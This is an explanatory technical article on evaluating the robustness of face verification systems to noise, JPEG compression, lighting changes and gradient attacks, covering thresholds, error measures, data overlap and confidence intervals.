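# Testing the robustness of face recognition: noise, compression, lighting, gradient attacks and repeatable records

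## How face recognition works and what a robustness test asks

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to confirm or discover a person's identity. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check travellers, and police forces to search photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces the first attempts to the 1960s, when Woody Bledsoe's system needed a person to mark the facial landmarks by hand. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973, and since the 2010s deep neural networks that learn from millions of photographs have replaced hand-designed measurements. The difficulty is much the same as in 1966, when Bledsoe and two co-authors described how head rotation and tilt, the strength and angle of the light, facial expression and ageing make two photographs of one person differ. A robustness test measures how much such changes,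 and changes that an attacker designs, alter a system's decisions.

Face recognition covers two tasks, verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's passport photograph against a new picture of the traveller. Identification is a one-to-many search for a face in a gallery of enrolled people. When the gallery is a watchlist, the correct result is often no match. Most published attack protocols use verification, which needs only pairs of images and one threshold, so it is the main case here.

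### From two photographs to a decision

Mahmoudifar (2026) runs pairs of images, each a passport photograph and a selfie of the same person, through a pipeline of publicly available parts. The work is a master's thesis at the University of Turku titled *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*.

The first part is a detector called MTCNN, a cascade of three small neural networks. One proposes regions that might hold a face, the next refines them, and the last outputs a bounding box and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. If the detector finds no face, the system has nothing to compare, and the input counts towards the rejection rate.

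The software then aligns the face, using the landmarks to bring the eyes, nose and mouth to roughly the same positions in every image, and crops it. Mahmoudifar's crops measure 160 × 160 pixels; many other systems use 112 × 112. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential 2015 model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

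A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding, which in this pipeline is a vector of 512 numbers. No single number stands for the shape of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Training places the vectors for images of the same person close together and those for different people far apart, and this must also hold for people who were not in the training data.

The system compares the two embeddings, $e_a$ and $e_b$, by cosine similarity:

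$$s(e_a, e_b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a \rVert \, \lVert e_b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. This suits current models because, as Kim and colleagues explain, the dominant training methods scale every embedding to the same length and separate people by angle.

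Finally, the system applies a threshold, τ, declaring a match if $s \ge \tau$ and a non-match otherwise. A higher threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine users.

Some invented three-number embeddings show the arithmetic. Suppose the passport photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the selfie has (1, 2, 2). The dot product is 8 and each vector has length 3, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. A stranger's photograph with the embedding (2, −2, 1) scores 4/9, or 0.44, against the passport. With τ at 0.60, the system accepts the woman and rejects the stranger. She then retakes the selfie in poor light, and its embedding is (1, 2, 0). The score falls to 0.596 and the system rejects her, although a friend would probably recognize her immediately in both selfies.

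### Robustness and clean accuracy

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines robustness as a model's ability to keep its predictions consistent when the input changes slightly. In verification, the prediction is the decision whether two photographs match, so robustness means that this decision stays stable under a stated set of changes to the input. A claim of robustness is meaningless without that set, because enough noise will make any face unrecognizable. An evaluator has to specify the kind of change, its strength, which of the two photographs it affects and where in the pipeline it enters.

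Evaluators often define the set of images by distance from the original. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) includes every image x′ for which $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \gamma$, where x is the original image and γ is a radius. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel value, γ is the perturbation budget ε. Distance is a poor way to describe dim light and compression, because they can change many pixel values by a large amount while leaving the face easy to recognise. Evaluators instead describe these changes by settings such as a brightness factor or a JPEG quality level.

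*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines adversarial robustness by two conditions: the model is correct on the original input, and no allowed change makes it wrong. The first condition is needed because a system that rejects every pair is stable but never recognizes a match.

Accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, does not measure robustness. Suppose two systems both use a threshold of 0.60 and accept every genuine pair in a test set, but one scores those pairs around 0.89 and the other around 0.61. Their clean accuracy on genuine pairs is identical, yet a small drop in scores would make the second system reject many of the pairs, while the first would still accept them. Accuracy on the older high-quality benchmarks is now often above 99%, so it shows almost none of these differences.

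Face recognition accuracy depends heavily on the images being compared. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers the October and November updates of the one-to-one evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. When NIST compared visa photographs with pictures from border crossings, the best algorithms had a false non-match rate of 0.14%, at a false match rate of one in a million. One of them, from TrueSight Laboratories, had a false non-match rate of 3.73% on images from self-service border kiosks, at the same false match rate. That is 373 wrong rejections in 10,000 genuine comparisons instead of 14. Kiosk pictures vary in both lighting and camera angle, so the gap cannot be attributed to lighting alone. A robustness test that changes one factor at a time can measure the effect of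 each.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case robustness concerns changes that arrive at random. The evaluator draws many noise patterns, or many lighting conditions, from a stated distribution and counts how often the decision survives. Zhao writes this as a probability:

$$PR(x) = \Pr\left[f(x') = f(x)\right]$$

Here f is the model's decision and x′ is a randomly altered version of x. If 990 of 1,000 noisy selfies still match the passport photograph, the estimate is 0.99.

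Worst-case robustness concerns the most damaging change within the budget, however rare. This is the change that most lowers the similarity score of a genuine pair or most raises the score of an impostor pair. The system fails the worst-case test if even one x′ within the budget flips the decision.

A rough calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Suppose that small changes affect the score roughly linearly and that every value carries the same weight. If noise moves each value up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is proportional to the square root of 37,632, about 194. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to lower the score, the effects add up and the total is proportional to 37,632. The attacker's pattern therefore moves the score about 194 times as far as typical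 random noise, although both change every value by ε.

If random noise of this size typically shifts the score by 0.002, the chosen pattern shifts it by about 0.39, and the woman's selfie falls from 0.89 to 0.50, well below the threshold. To push the score below the threshold, random noise would need a shift about 145 times its typical size, which no feasible number of draws would produce, so the average-case test would show complete stability. Real networks weight pixels unequally, which shrinks the ratio between the chosen and random shifts, and they are not linear, which makes the ratio inexact. Even so, this difference is why gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD work, since the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

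Zhao reviews three methods that train models to withstand random perturbations and judges that they bring "quite limited improvement" against worst-case perturbations.

If somebody proves that no change in a set can flip a decision, then random draws from that set cannot flip it either. In practice, random tests and attack tests rarely use the same set of changes. An attack might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, while halving a room's brightness takes a pixel on the cheek from 180 to 90, a change more than eleven times as large. Good results within the attack's limit therefore don't show how the system performs in the dim room. Most attack tests also don't prove that a system is robust even within that limit. As *Get Global Guarantees* points out, a failed attack means only that nobody has found an adversarial example yet, and a better attack may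 still find one.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative. It proposes a middle course, requiring correct answers for most perturbations rather than all. Zhao goes further and argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign environments. That seems right for software that sorts holiday pictures, but it is hard to accept for a border gate, where someone may gain from an error and will choose changes deliberately.

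### Where ordinary change ends and attack begins

Research on image models usually treats attacks and common corruptions as separate subjects. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image classifiers, calls them the two major types of robustness. For faces, the two need to be distinguished carefully. Kilany and Mahfouz define an adversarial example as an image deliberately altered to mislead the model. They also describe such alterations as imperceptible, which is true of the usual attack but isn't needed for the definition.

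A dim room is benign because nobody chose the light for its effect on the score, though it may cause more missed matches than many attacks do. Lighting can also be used deliberately. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) cites work on adversarial relighting, in which the lighting itself is the attack.

A heavily compressed upload can look dreadful and still be benign, because the website compresses the file to save storage and gets no feedback from the face recognition system. A person could instead save one photograph at 50 quality settings and submit whichever version fails to match. That file may be byte-for-byte identical to one the website would have produced, but selecting from 50 versions raises the chance of finding a failure. If each setting caused a failure 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of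 the 50 would fail 64% of the time. Real settings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still reflect the search more than the compression.

Beauty filters are the best-measured of the four. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects of Facial Filters*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) applied 125 filters from four apps to 3,000 controlled photographs of 1,000 people. They measured d-prime, the gap between the average genuine score and the average impostor score in units of the scores' spread; higher is better. Unfiltered images gave 12.66 with the best of five models. Comparing filtered photographs with unfiltered ones gave 12.06 for the five mildest Instagram filters and 4.59 for the five worst. Filters that warp the shape of the face did the most harm, and changes of colour did little. The amount of visible alteration was a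 poor guide to the harm, since Instagram filters that changed under 20% of the pixels averaged 7.99, while those that changed 60–80% averaged 11.37. Even the worst of these filters is benign when a user picks it for a joke, but trying one filter after another to find one that defeats the match is an attack.

Whether make-up counts as an attack likewise depends on its purpose. Make-up worn to a party is benign, but an attacker can use it to avoid a match, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, or to pass as another person, which they call impersonation. In tests by Ozturk and colleagues, apps whose filters mostly add make-up or adjust colour had mild effects. Those were digital filters made to look attractive, so we can infer little from them about make-up that somebody has optimised against a network.

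Intent and search usually go together. An evaluator who runs PGD in a laboratory means no harm, but the resulting image is still adversarial because an algorithm selected it to make recognition fail. A person who wears heavy make-up to avoid recognition but never checks whether it works has the intent without the search. This is still an attack, but a weak one that gives a poor estimate of the worst case.

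### The parts of a protocol

A test protocol has six parts, and their order matters because each depends on the ones before it.

1. **System.** The evaluator fixes the detector, the alignment method, the crop size, the embedding network and the similarity measure. A different detector makes a different system.
2. **Baseline.** The system runs on unaltered pairs. The evaluator chooses the threshold on separate data and then freezes it, as Mahmoudifar does; a threshold that moves after the attacks would blur the comparison with the clean result.
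3. **Perturbations.** Noise, compression and lighting changes go in one at a time, at rising severity levels.
4. **Attacks.** The evaluator states the budget, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the goal, which is a lower score for genuine pairs and a higher one for impostor pairs.
5. **Scoring.** False matches and false non-matches at the frozen threshold stay separate, since one may admit an intruder and the other turns away a legitimate user. Rejections and attack success rates get figures of their own.
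6. **Records.** The run log holds the data, software versions, settings, random seeds and outputs that another laboratory would need to repeat the run.

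## The clean baseline, the threshold and the error measures

Before altering any image, the evaluator chooses the people in the test, pairs their photographs, sets the threshold and decides how to count errors. A mistake here can change an error rate tenfold, even if the evaluator later applies the noise or the attack carefully.

### People and pairs

The evaluator splits the data by person, so that all of a person's photographs are in either the validation set or the test set. Mahmoudifar uses this identity-disjoint design. If someone appeared in both sets, the evaluator would have fitted the threshold partly to that person's face, and their test results would be a poor guide to how the system performs on new people.

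The model's training data raise the same problem. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), excludes anyone whose data helped to develop or tune the system. Public benchmarks often break this rule because different groups assembled the training and test collections from photographs on the web. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, checked the popular test set LFW against the popular training set MS1MV2. A matcher picked the two most similar MS1MV2 images for each of 12,000 LFW images, and human annotators judged all 24,000 pairs. They found 2,009 of the LFW people, or 46.93%, in the training set.

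The researchers then trained six recognition methods on two versions of MS1MV2, one that kept the shared people, with their labels corrected, and one that dropped them. Keeping them raised average accuracy on LFW and two harder variants by only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. With the labels left uncorrected, four of the six methods did slightly worse with the shared people than without. Overlap hardly changed accuracy in these tests, but accuracy is an insensitive measure, and the harm is much greater at strict thresholds.

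Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) automated most of the check in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. They used a matcher trained on other data, because a model gives high scores to the people it trained on. For each test subject, the matcher found the most similar face among about two million people in WebFace42M, a large training collection. Among that many candidates, even a stranger has a near look-alike, so the researchers ran the same search for 4,000 people whose own entries they had hidden. They flagged only test subjects whose best match scored higher than the best matches of 99.9% of those people. This flagged 14.3% of the 3,531 subjects in IJB-C, a benchmark that the creators of WebFace42M had tried to keep out of their collection.

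Human reviewers confirmed about 69% of a sample of 100 flags. That is fewer than the calibration implies, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce only about four wrong flags in all of IJB-C. Either the calibration doesn't hold for IJB-C's photographs or the reviewers missed many real matches. An evaluator should treat such flags as candidates for inspection. When a vendor keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't run the check, and new photographs of people who are not public figures are the safest choice.

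The evaluator then chooses one list of pairs and uses it in every condition. LFW comes with such a list, with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs in ten equal folds. If each condition used new random pairs, differences in the results could come from the choice of pairs as well as from the noise.

The choice of impostor pairs also affects the result. In its standard, ISO/IEC notes that false matches can be much more common between people born in the same country than between people from distant countries, so pairing random strangers may make a system look safer than it would be at a national border. ISO/IEC also asks testers to declare whether they include twins and close relatives.

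Wrong labels are especially harmful among the impostor pairs. Wu and colleagues found Arnold Schwarzenegger under three different identities in MS1MV2, and in a test set two such identities would give an "impostor" pair with a score near 1. Someone has to look at the photographs in very high-scoring impostor pairs to find these errors. Deleting every such pair would also remove real look-alikes and, as Dai and colleagues point out, would cap the impostor scores and make the system seem better than it is.

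### Setting the threshold

With the pairs fixed, the system scores them all, and two error rates follow for any threshold τ:

$$FMR(\tau) = \frac{\text{impostor comparisons with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all completed impostor comparisons}}$$

$$FNMR(\tau) = \frac{\text{genuine comparisons with } s < \tau}{\text{all completed genuine comparisons}}$$

As τ rises, the false match rate (FMR) falls and the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises. The equal error rate is their value at the threshold where the two are equal, or as nearly equal as the data allow. Mahmoudifar's frozen threshold is the one that gives equal error on the validation set.

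The alternative is to decide first how many false matches the application can bear. The evaluator picks a target α, such as one in a million, finds the lowest threshold that meets it, and reports the FNMR at that threshold:

$$\tau(\alpha) = \min\{\tau : FMR(\tau) \le \alpha\}$$

NIST will use this measure, FNMR at a fixed FMR, to screen new entrants to its identification evaluation from 30 November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

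In practice the evaluator sorts the N impostor scores from highest to lowest and takes the one in position αN, rounded up. With 30 million scores and a target of one in a million, it is the 30th highest. A few look-alikes therefore determine the threshold, which is why overlap with the training data is so harmful here. Training pushes the people in the training set apart, so the highest impostor scores among them are unusually low, and both the threshold and the FNMR come out too low.

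Dai and colleagues measured the effect of having the same people in the training and test data by keeping the model fixed and removing those people from the test. FNMR rose 3.6 times at an FMR of one in 10,000, 6.3 times at one in 100,000 and 13.9 times at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. This was an extreme case, because the test data were MS1MV3, itself a training collection, and the search for overlap had flagged 88.6% of its identities. The effect should be smaller on a benchmark with little overlap. Overlap could also distort a robustness test, though the study didn't measure this. If the model separates familiar people by a wider margin, noise and attacks will probably change fewer of its decisions about them.

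### Equal error or one in a million

The choice of threshold can completely change the apparent effect of an attack. In an invented example, a system's genuine scores average 0.70 and its impostor scores average 0.10, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The equal-error threshold is 0.40, and the threshold for an FMR of one in a million is 0.575. An attack then lowers every genuine score by 0.20 and raises every impostor score by 0.20.

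| | Threshold 0.40 (equal error) | Threshold 0.575 (FMR of one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| FNMR, clean | 0.13% | 10.6% |
| FNMR, attacked | 15.9% | 77.4% |
| FMR, clean | 0.13% | 0.0001% |
| FMR, attacked | 15.9% | 0.3% |

The columns differ only in the threshold. An evaluator using the equal-error threshold would report that the attack gets one impostor in six accepted. At the strict threshold, it gets one in 340 accepted but locks out three quarters of the genuine users. One in 340 is about 0.3%, which is still nearly 3,000 times the impostor acceptance rate that the operator chose. Real attacks shift each pair by a different amount and real scores are not exactly normal, so only the general pattern applies to real systems, not the exact figures.

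Attack results measured at the equal-error threshold are a poor guide to how a border gate will perform at a false match rate of one in a million. ISO/IEC deprecates the equal error rate as a summary of performance, and asks that any overall figure reflect the consequences of errors and the security level of the application. The evaluator should test at the threshold the system will use in service, or at several thresholds if nobody knows it yet.

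### Why the threshold stays frozen

Suppose that heavy compression lowers the same system's average genuine score from 0.70 to 0.50 and does not change the impostor scores. At the frozen threshold of 0.40, FNMR rises from 0.13% to 15.9%. If the evaluator re-tunes to equal error on the compressed images, the threshold moves to 0.30 and both error rates are 2.3%. The 2.3% figure does not describe a system in actual use, because a real gate can't change its threshold for each traveller's photograph, and using 0.30 for everybody would raise false matches on clean images 17-fold.

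Re-tuning the threshold to a fixed FMR hides a different failure, a rise in false matches. For example, if blur makes all faces look more alike and raises the average impostor score from 0.10 to 0.20, the system accepts 87 impostors in a million instead of one at the frozen threshold of 0.575. Re-tuning raises the threshold until the FMR is one in a million again, so the damage appears only as a higher FNMR.

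An evaluator can re-tune the threshold by accident. The usual scoring script for LFW chooses the most accurate threshold on nine folds and applies it to the tenth, so running it on noisy images re-tunes the threshold for every noise level.

Re-tuning is still useful because it shows how much information about identity survives the change. ISO/IEC recommends plotting FNMR against FMR as the threshold varies, which gives a detection error trade-off curve. If compression leaves the curve where it was, the system can still tell people apart and only its threshold is wrong. If the curve gets worse, no threshold will restore the old performance. Results with separate thresholds are also relevant for a kiosk that takes all its pictures in one dim corridor, since its operator can calibrate it with validation images taken there. Where one threshold has to serve every condition, the standard suggests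 joining the points on the different curves that share a threshold, to show how both error rates change.

Neither argument for re-tuning the threshold holds for attacks. An operator doesn't know which images an attacker has altered, so a stricter threshold has to apply to everybody, and the evaluator has to report how many more genuine matches it rejects on clean images.

### Failed captures

FMR and FNMR count only completed comparisons, so an input in which the detector finds no face changes neither. It counts towards the rejection rate instead:

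$$r = \frac{\text{inputs that yield no comparison}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

ISO/IEC calls this the failure-to-acquire rate and combines it with the comparison errors to give the false reject rate (FRR) and the false accept rate (FAR). Many papers use these names for FNMR and FMR, so a reader has to check the definitions. In the standard they describe a person's whole attempt to get through, and for a single attempt

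$$FRR = r + FNMR\,(1 - r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad FAR = FMR\,(1 - r).$$

The false reject rate should count travellers whose faces the camera can't find as well as those whose scores are too low, because both are turned away. Failed captures also reduce the false accept rate, because an impostor whose face the camera can't find doesn't get in.

The distinction between FNMR and the false reject rate matters a lot at high severity levels. Suppose that under mild noise the detector rejects 10 of 1,000 genuine attempts and 99 of the other 990 comparisons fail, giving an FNMR of 10%. Under severe noise it rejects 400, and 48 of the remaining 600 comparisons fail, giving an FNMR of 8%. FNMR improves as the noise gets worse because the detector has removed the hardest images from the count. The false reject rate includes those rejections, so it rises from 10.9% to 44.8%.

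These formulas cover one attempt. If the system allows three, testers can't cube the false reject rate, because whatever spoiled the first picture will often spoil the next two. The standard therefore requires them to measure multi-attempt rates directly. When enrolment can also fail, the standard's generalized rates include failures to enrol.

### Accuracy and attack success rate

Accuracy under perturbation is the share of completed comparisons that the system decides correctly on altered images, at the frozen threshold. When the test has equal numbers of genuine and impostor comparisons,

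$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FMR + FNMR}{2}.$$

In a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor attempts, a system that rejects 10% of genuine users and accepts no impostors has an accuracy of 95%. A system that accepts every genuine user and 10% of impostors has the same accuracy, but it would be unsuitable for controlling entry to a building. Accuracy is useful for a quick comparison if both error rates are reported with it.

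For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$ASR = \frac{\text{correct decisions that the attack turns into errors}}{\text{decisions that were correct before the attack}}$$

The attack success rate, like the error rates, needs separate figures for genuine and impostor pairs. It has no equivalent in the ISO/IEC standard, which excludes deliberate subversion. An ordinary false match rate (FMR) is measured with impostors who show their own faces and make no attempt to resemble anyone else, so an FMR of one in a million does not estimate an attacker's chance of success.

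Mahmoudifar attacks only pairs that the clean system decides correctly. That isolates the effect of the attack, because a pair that was already wrong can't count as a success. But it also hides the system's total error. If e is the clean error rate and the pairs that were already wrong stay wrong, the total is

$$e + (1 - e) \times ASR.$$

Two systems can have the same published attack success rate but different error rates under attack. If an attack succeeds on 40% of the genuine pairs that each system accepts when the images are clean, a system that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine pairs on clean images will reject 40.6% under attack, while one that wrongly rejects 30% on clean images will reject 58%.

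Attacking only the pairs that a system decides correctly can favour the weaker system, because its hardest pairs are excluded. To compare two systems, an evaluator can attack the pairs that both decide correctly, then report each system's total error on the full list of pairs. Tests with ordinary noise need the full list from the start, because noise can also correct a wrong decision by moving the score across the threshold.

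### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a system makes no false matches on LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs. If its true FMR is p and the comparisons are independent, the probability of this result is $(1 - p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000. We can therefore be 95% confident only that the FMR is below about one in 1,000, a thousand times the rate that a border agency might want. More generally, if a system makes no errors in n independent comparisons, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To support a claim of one in a million, the system would need to complete about 3 million impostor comparisons without a false match.

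Measuring an error rate takes more data than bounding it. Under the ISO/IEC "rule of 30", once a test has produced 30 errors, the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate, with 90% confidence. For an error rate of one in a million, that takes about 30 million comparisons. Getting within 10% takes at least 260 errors.

The same limits apply to the validation set used to set the threshold. With 3,000 impostor scores and a target FMR of one in a million, the position of the threshold score is 0.003, which rounds up to 1, so the evaluator takes the highest score as the threshold. The observed FMR at that threshold is one in 3,000, even if the report states it as one in a million.

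Three million fully independent comparisons would need 6 million people, because each person could be used only once. Testers instead compare everyone with everyone. G people form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,450 people are enough for 3 million comparisons. These comparisons are not fully independent, because the pairs share people, and one person with a very common sort of face may cause dozens of false matches.

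Dai and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of comparisons, the number of independent ones that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1 - p)}{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured error rate and Var is its variance. IJB-C's official protocol has 15.6 million impostor comparisons, but the researchers found that, at an FMR of one in a million, these were equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. That gives fewer than three independent false matches, too few to support the FNMR figures that many papers report at that FMR.

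Genuine pairs have the same problem whenever each person supplies several. Suppose 100 people make ten attempts each, and 20 of the 1,000 comparisons are false non-matches, an FNMR of 2%. If 20 different people fail once, the standard's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If two people fail all ten times, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 1,000 comparisons give only as much precision as 99 independent ones. More attempts by the same people would barely reduce that error, so the evaluator needs more people.

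### Confidence intervals when pairs share people

One remedy is to resample by identity, a form of the bootstrap. For FNMR the steps are simple:

1. Draw 100 people at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the pairs of each person drawn, and recalculate FNMR.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

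Resampling single pairs would treat a person's ten failures as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

Confidence intervals are harder to calculate for FMR, because each impostor pair involves two people. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) compares six methods on simulated and real data. In one simulation, with 50 people and five images of each, two algorithms had the same true FMR. Three of the methods, including the standard interval for independent data, could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. The "vertex" bootstrap, which draws people and then rebuilds the pairs among them, did well when errors were common.

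All the bootstraps had trouble when errors were rare. If the data contain no errors, no resample can contain any either, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval, with its variance adjusted for shared people. With n as the effective number of comparisons and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

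For the test in which two people fail all ten times, n = 99 gives an interval from 0.5% to 7.0%. Counting all 1,000 comparisons as independent would give 1.3% to 3.1%. Even the adjusted interval was sometimes too narrow on a real collection of police mugshots. The researchers suggest that different people's pictures may not have been independent, for example because everyone photographed on a given day had the same camera and lighting.

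The uncertainty in FNMR at a fixed FMR includes the uncertainty in the threshold. To account for this, Fogliato and colleagues find the confidence interval for FMR, calculate FNMR intervals at the thresholds corresponding to its two ends, and report the full range from the lowest FNMR bound to the highest.

### Comparing two conditions

A robustness test mostly measures differences between conditions, and using the same list of pairs in each condition makes those differences easier to detect. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 people, with one genuine pair each, and makes 40 errors on clean images and 56 on noisy ones. If the clean and noisy images showed separate groups of people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and a careful evaluator would hesitate to attribute the extra errors to the noise.

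The clean and noisy conditions use the same pairs of photographs, so the results can be compared pair by pair. Suppose that 36 pairs fail in both conditions, 4 fail only when clean and 20 fail only when noisy. The 36 give no evidence about the effect of noise. If noise made no difference, the other 24 should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 4 would have a probability of about 0.15%. This method, McNemar's test, gives a fairly clear result where treating the totals of 40 and 56 failures as independent would leave doubt, and it needs no extra photographs.

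McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so it suits one pair per person. With several pairs per person, the evaluator can go back to resampling people. Each draw uses the same people in both conditions and yields one difference in FNMR. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the noise probably had an effect. Testing three kinds of perturbation at five severity levels requires 15 such comparisons, which at the 5% significance level would produce 0.75 false alarms on average if none of the perturbations had an effect. The evaluator should decide in advance which comparisons matter, or use a stricter significance level for all of them.

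## Noise, compression and lighting changes

To test ordinary degradation, an evaluator alters the photographs in the fixed list of pairs, one kind of change at a time, and scores them again at the frozen threshold. Most published tests use similar operations, including several kinds of noise, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. A "brightness" setting can produce different images in different programs, so the evaluator has to state the formulas.

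The formulas below for noise, brightness and contrast are YAMLE's versions of those in ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers. YAMLE is a machine-learning software package. In the formulas, x is one colour value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

### Noise

Additive Gaussian noise is a rough model of the electronic noise in a camera sensor. The program adds a random number to each colour value, with a new draw for every value:

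$$x' = \text{clip}(x + n), \qquad n \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise, which is the same for dark and bright pixels. At σ = 0.08, a value of 180 on the 0–255 scale typically moves by about 20 steps. At σ = 0.38, it typically moves by 97 steps, and about a quarter of such values end up at full black or full white.

Shot noise comes from light itself. Photons reach the sensor at random, so two exposures of the same scene collect slightly different numbers of them. The program draws a count from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random arrivals:

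$$x' = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}\right)$$

c is the average count for a fully white value, so a lower c means less light and more noise. Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/c}$. With c = 60, a value of 180 typically moves by 28 steps, or 15% of its size. A value of 30 moves by only 11 steps, but that is 38% of its size, which is why dim pictures look grainy. With c = 3, only four values are possible after clipping: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

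Impulse noise imitates faulty transmission by replacing a share p of the colour values with 0 or 1, each equally likely. The program treats the red, green and blue values separately, so p = 3% alters about 9% of the pixels, most of which become coloured specks.

All three models treat the noise in neighbouring pixels as independent. In a real photograph the noise is correlated, because the camera fills in colours from neighbouring sensor cells, smooths away part of the noise and then compresses the file. The remaining noise tends to form soft blotches, which may cause errors even in a network that handles independent specks well.

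### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually halves the resolution of the colour, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform patch to fine stripes and checks. The discrete cosine transform gives the amount of each pattern:

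$$F(u,v) = \frac{C(u)\,C(v)}{4} \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} f(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here f(i, j) is a pixel value on the 0–255 scale minus 128, C(0) is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and C is 1 for every other index. The coefficient F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average, and larger values of u and v correspond to finer detail.

Apart from small rounding errors, the transform loses nothing. The loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q and stores only the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by q again:

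$$F'(u,v) = q(u,v) \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right)$$

The quality setting Q, from 1 to 100, controls the step sizes. In libjpeg, the most common JPEG software, each step is an entry T from a standard table multiplied by a factor:

$$q(u,v) \approx T(u,v) \times \begin{cases} 50/Q & Q < 50 \\ 2 - Q/50 & Q \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

If a coefficient is 50 and its table entry is 24, the step at quality 50 is 24 and the decoder restores 48. At quality 25 the step is 48, and the decoder again restores 48. At quality 10 the step is 120, so the coefficient rounds to zero and the stripe pattern it represents disappears from the block. Fine detail is generally lost first because the table has larger entries for most of the finer patterns. At quality 7 even the average brightness of a block changes in jumps of about 14 on the 0–255 scale, so a smoothly shaded cheek breaks up into squares.

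*SEED* (2026), a benchmark for tracing edits to face images, describes JPEG compression as removing high-frequency detail, while additive noise disturbs nearly all frequencies.

### Brightness and contrast

The ImageNet-C code changes brightness by converting each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where the value V is the largest of the pixel's three colour values. It adds a constant b to V, clips the result and converts the pixel back. Its five settings for b range from 0.1 to 0.5, so every level makes the image brighter, and a system that passes them all can still fail in dim light.

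Adding a constant also differs from changing the exposure. A longer exposure multiplies the light from every part of the scene by the same factor, whereas adding a constant brightens dark areas by a larger factor than bright ones. With b = 0.3, a patch of skin in shadow goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and a lit patch from 0.6 to 0.9, so their ratio falls from 3 to 1.8. *Beyond Landmark Extraction* (2026), a test of geometric features for image classification, uses brightness multipliers instead, which are closer to what a camera does.

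A contrast change moves every value towards the average μ of its colour channel:

$$x' = \text{clip}\left(\mu + c\,(x - \mu)\right)$$

The factor c is below 1 at all five levels, so the test only reduces contrast. At the lowest setting, 0.05, the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 steps out of 255. The picture looks almost uniformly grey, but a computer can still recover most of the face by stretching the range again.

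### Light from one side

*A survey of facial recognition techniques* (2026) lists illumination, with age and pose, among the main obstacles to accurate face recognition. But the difficulty with real lighting is mostly its direction, and brightness and contrast settings can't reproduce that. A simple model of a matt surface shows why. The brightness of a point p on the face is

$$I(p) = \rho(p)\left[a + d\,\max\left(0,\ \mathbf{n}(p)\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}\right)\right].$$

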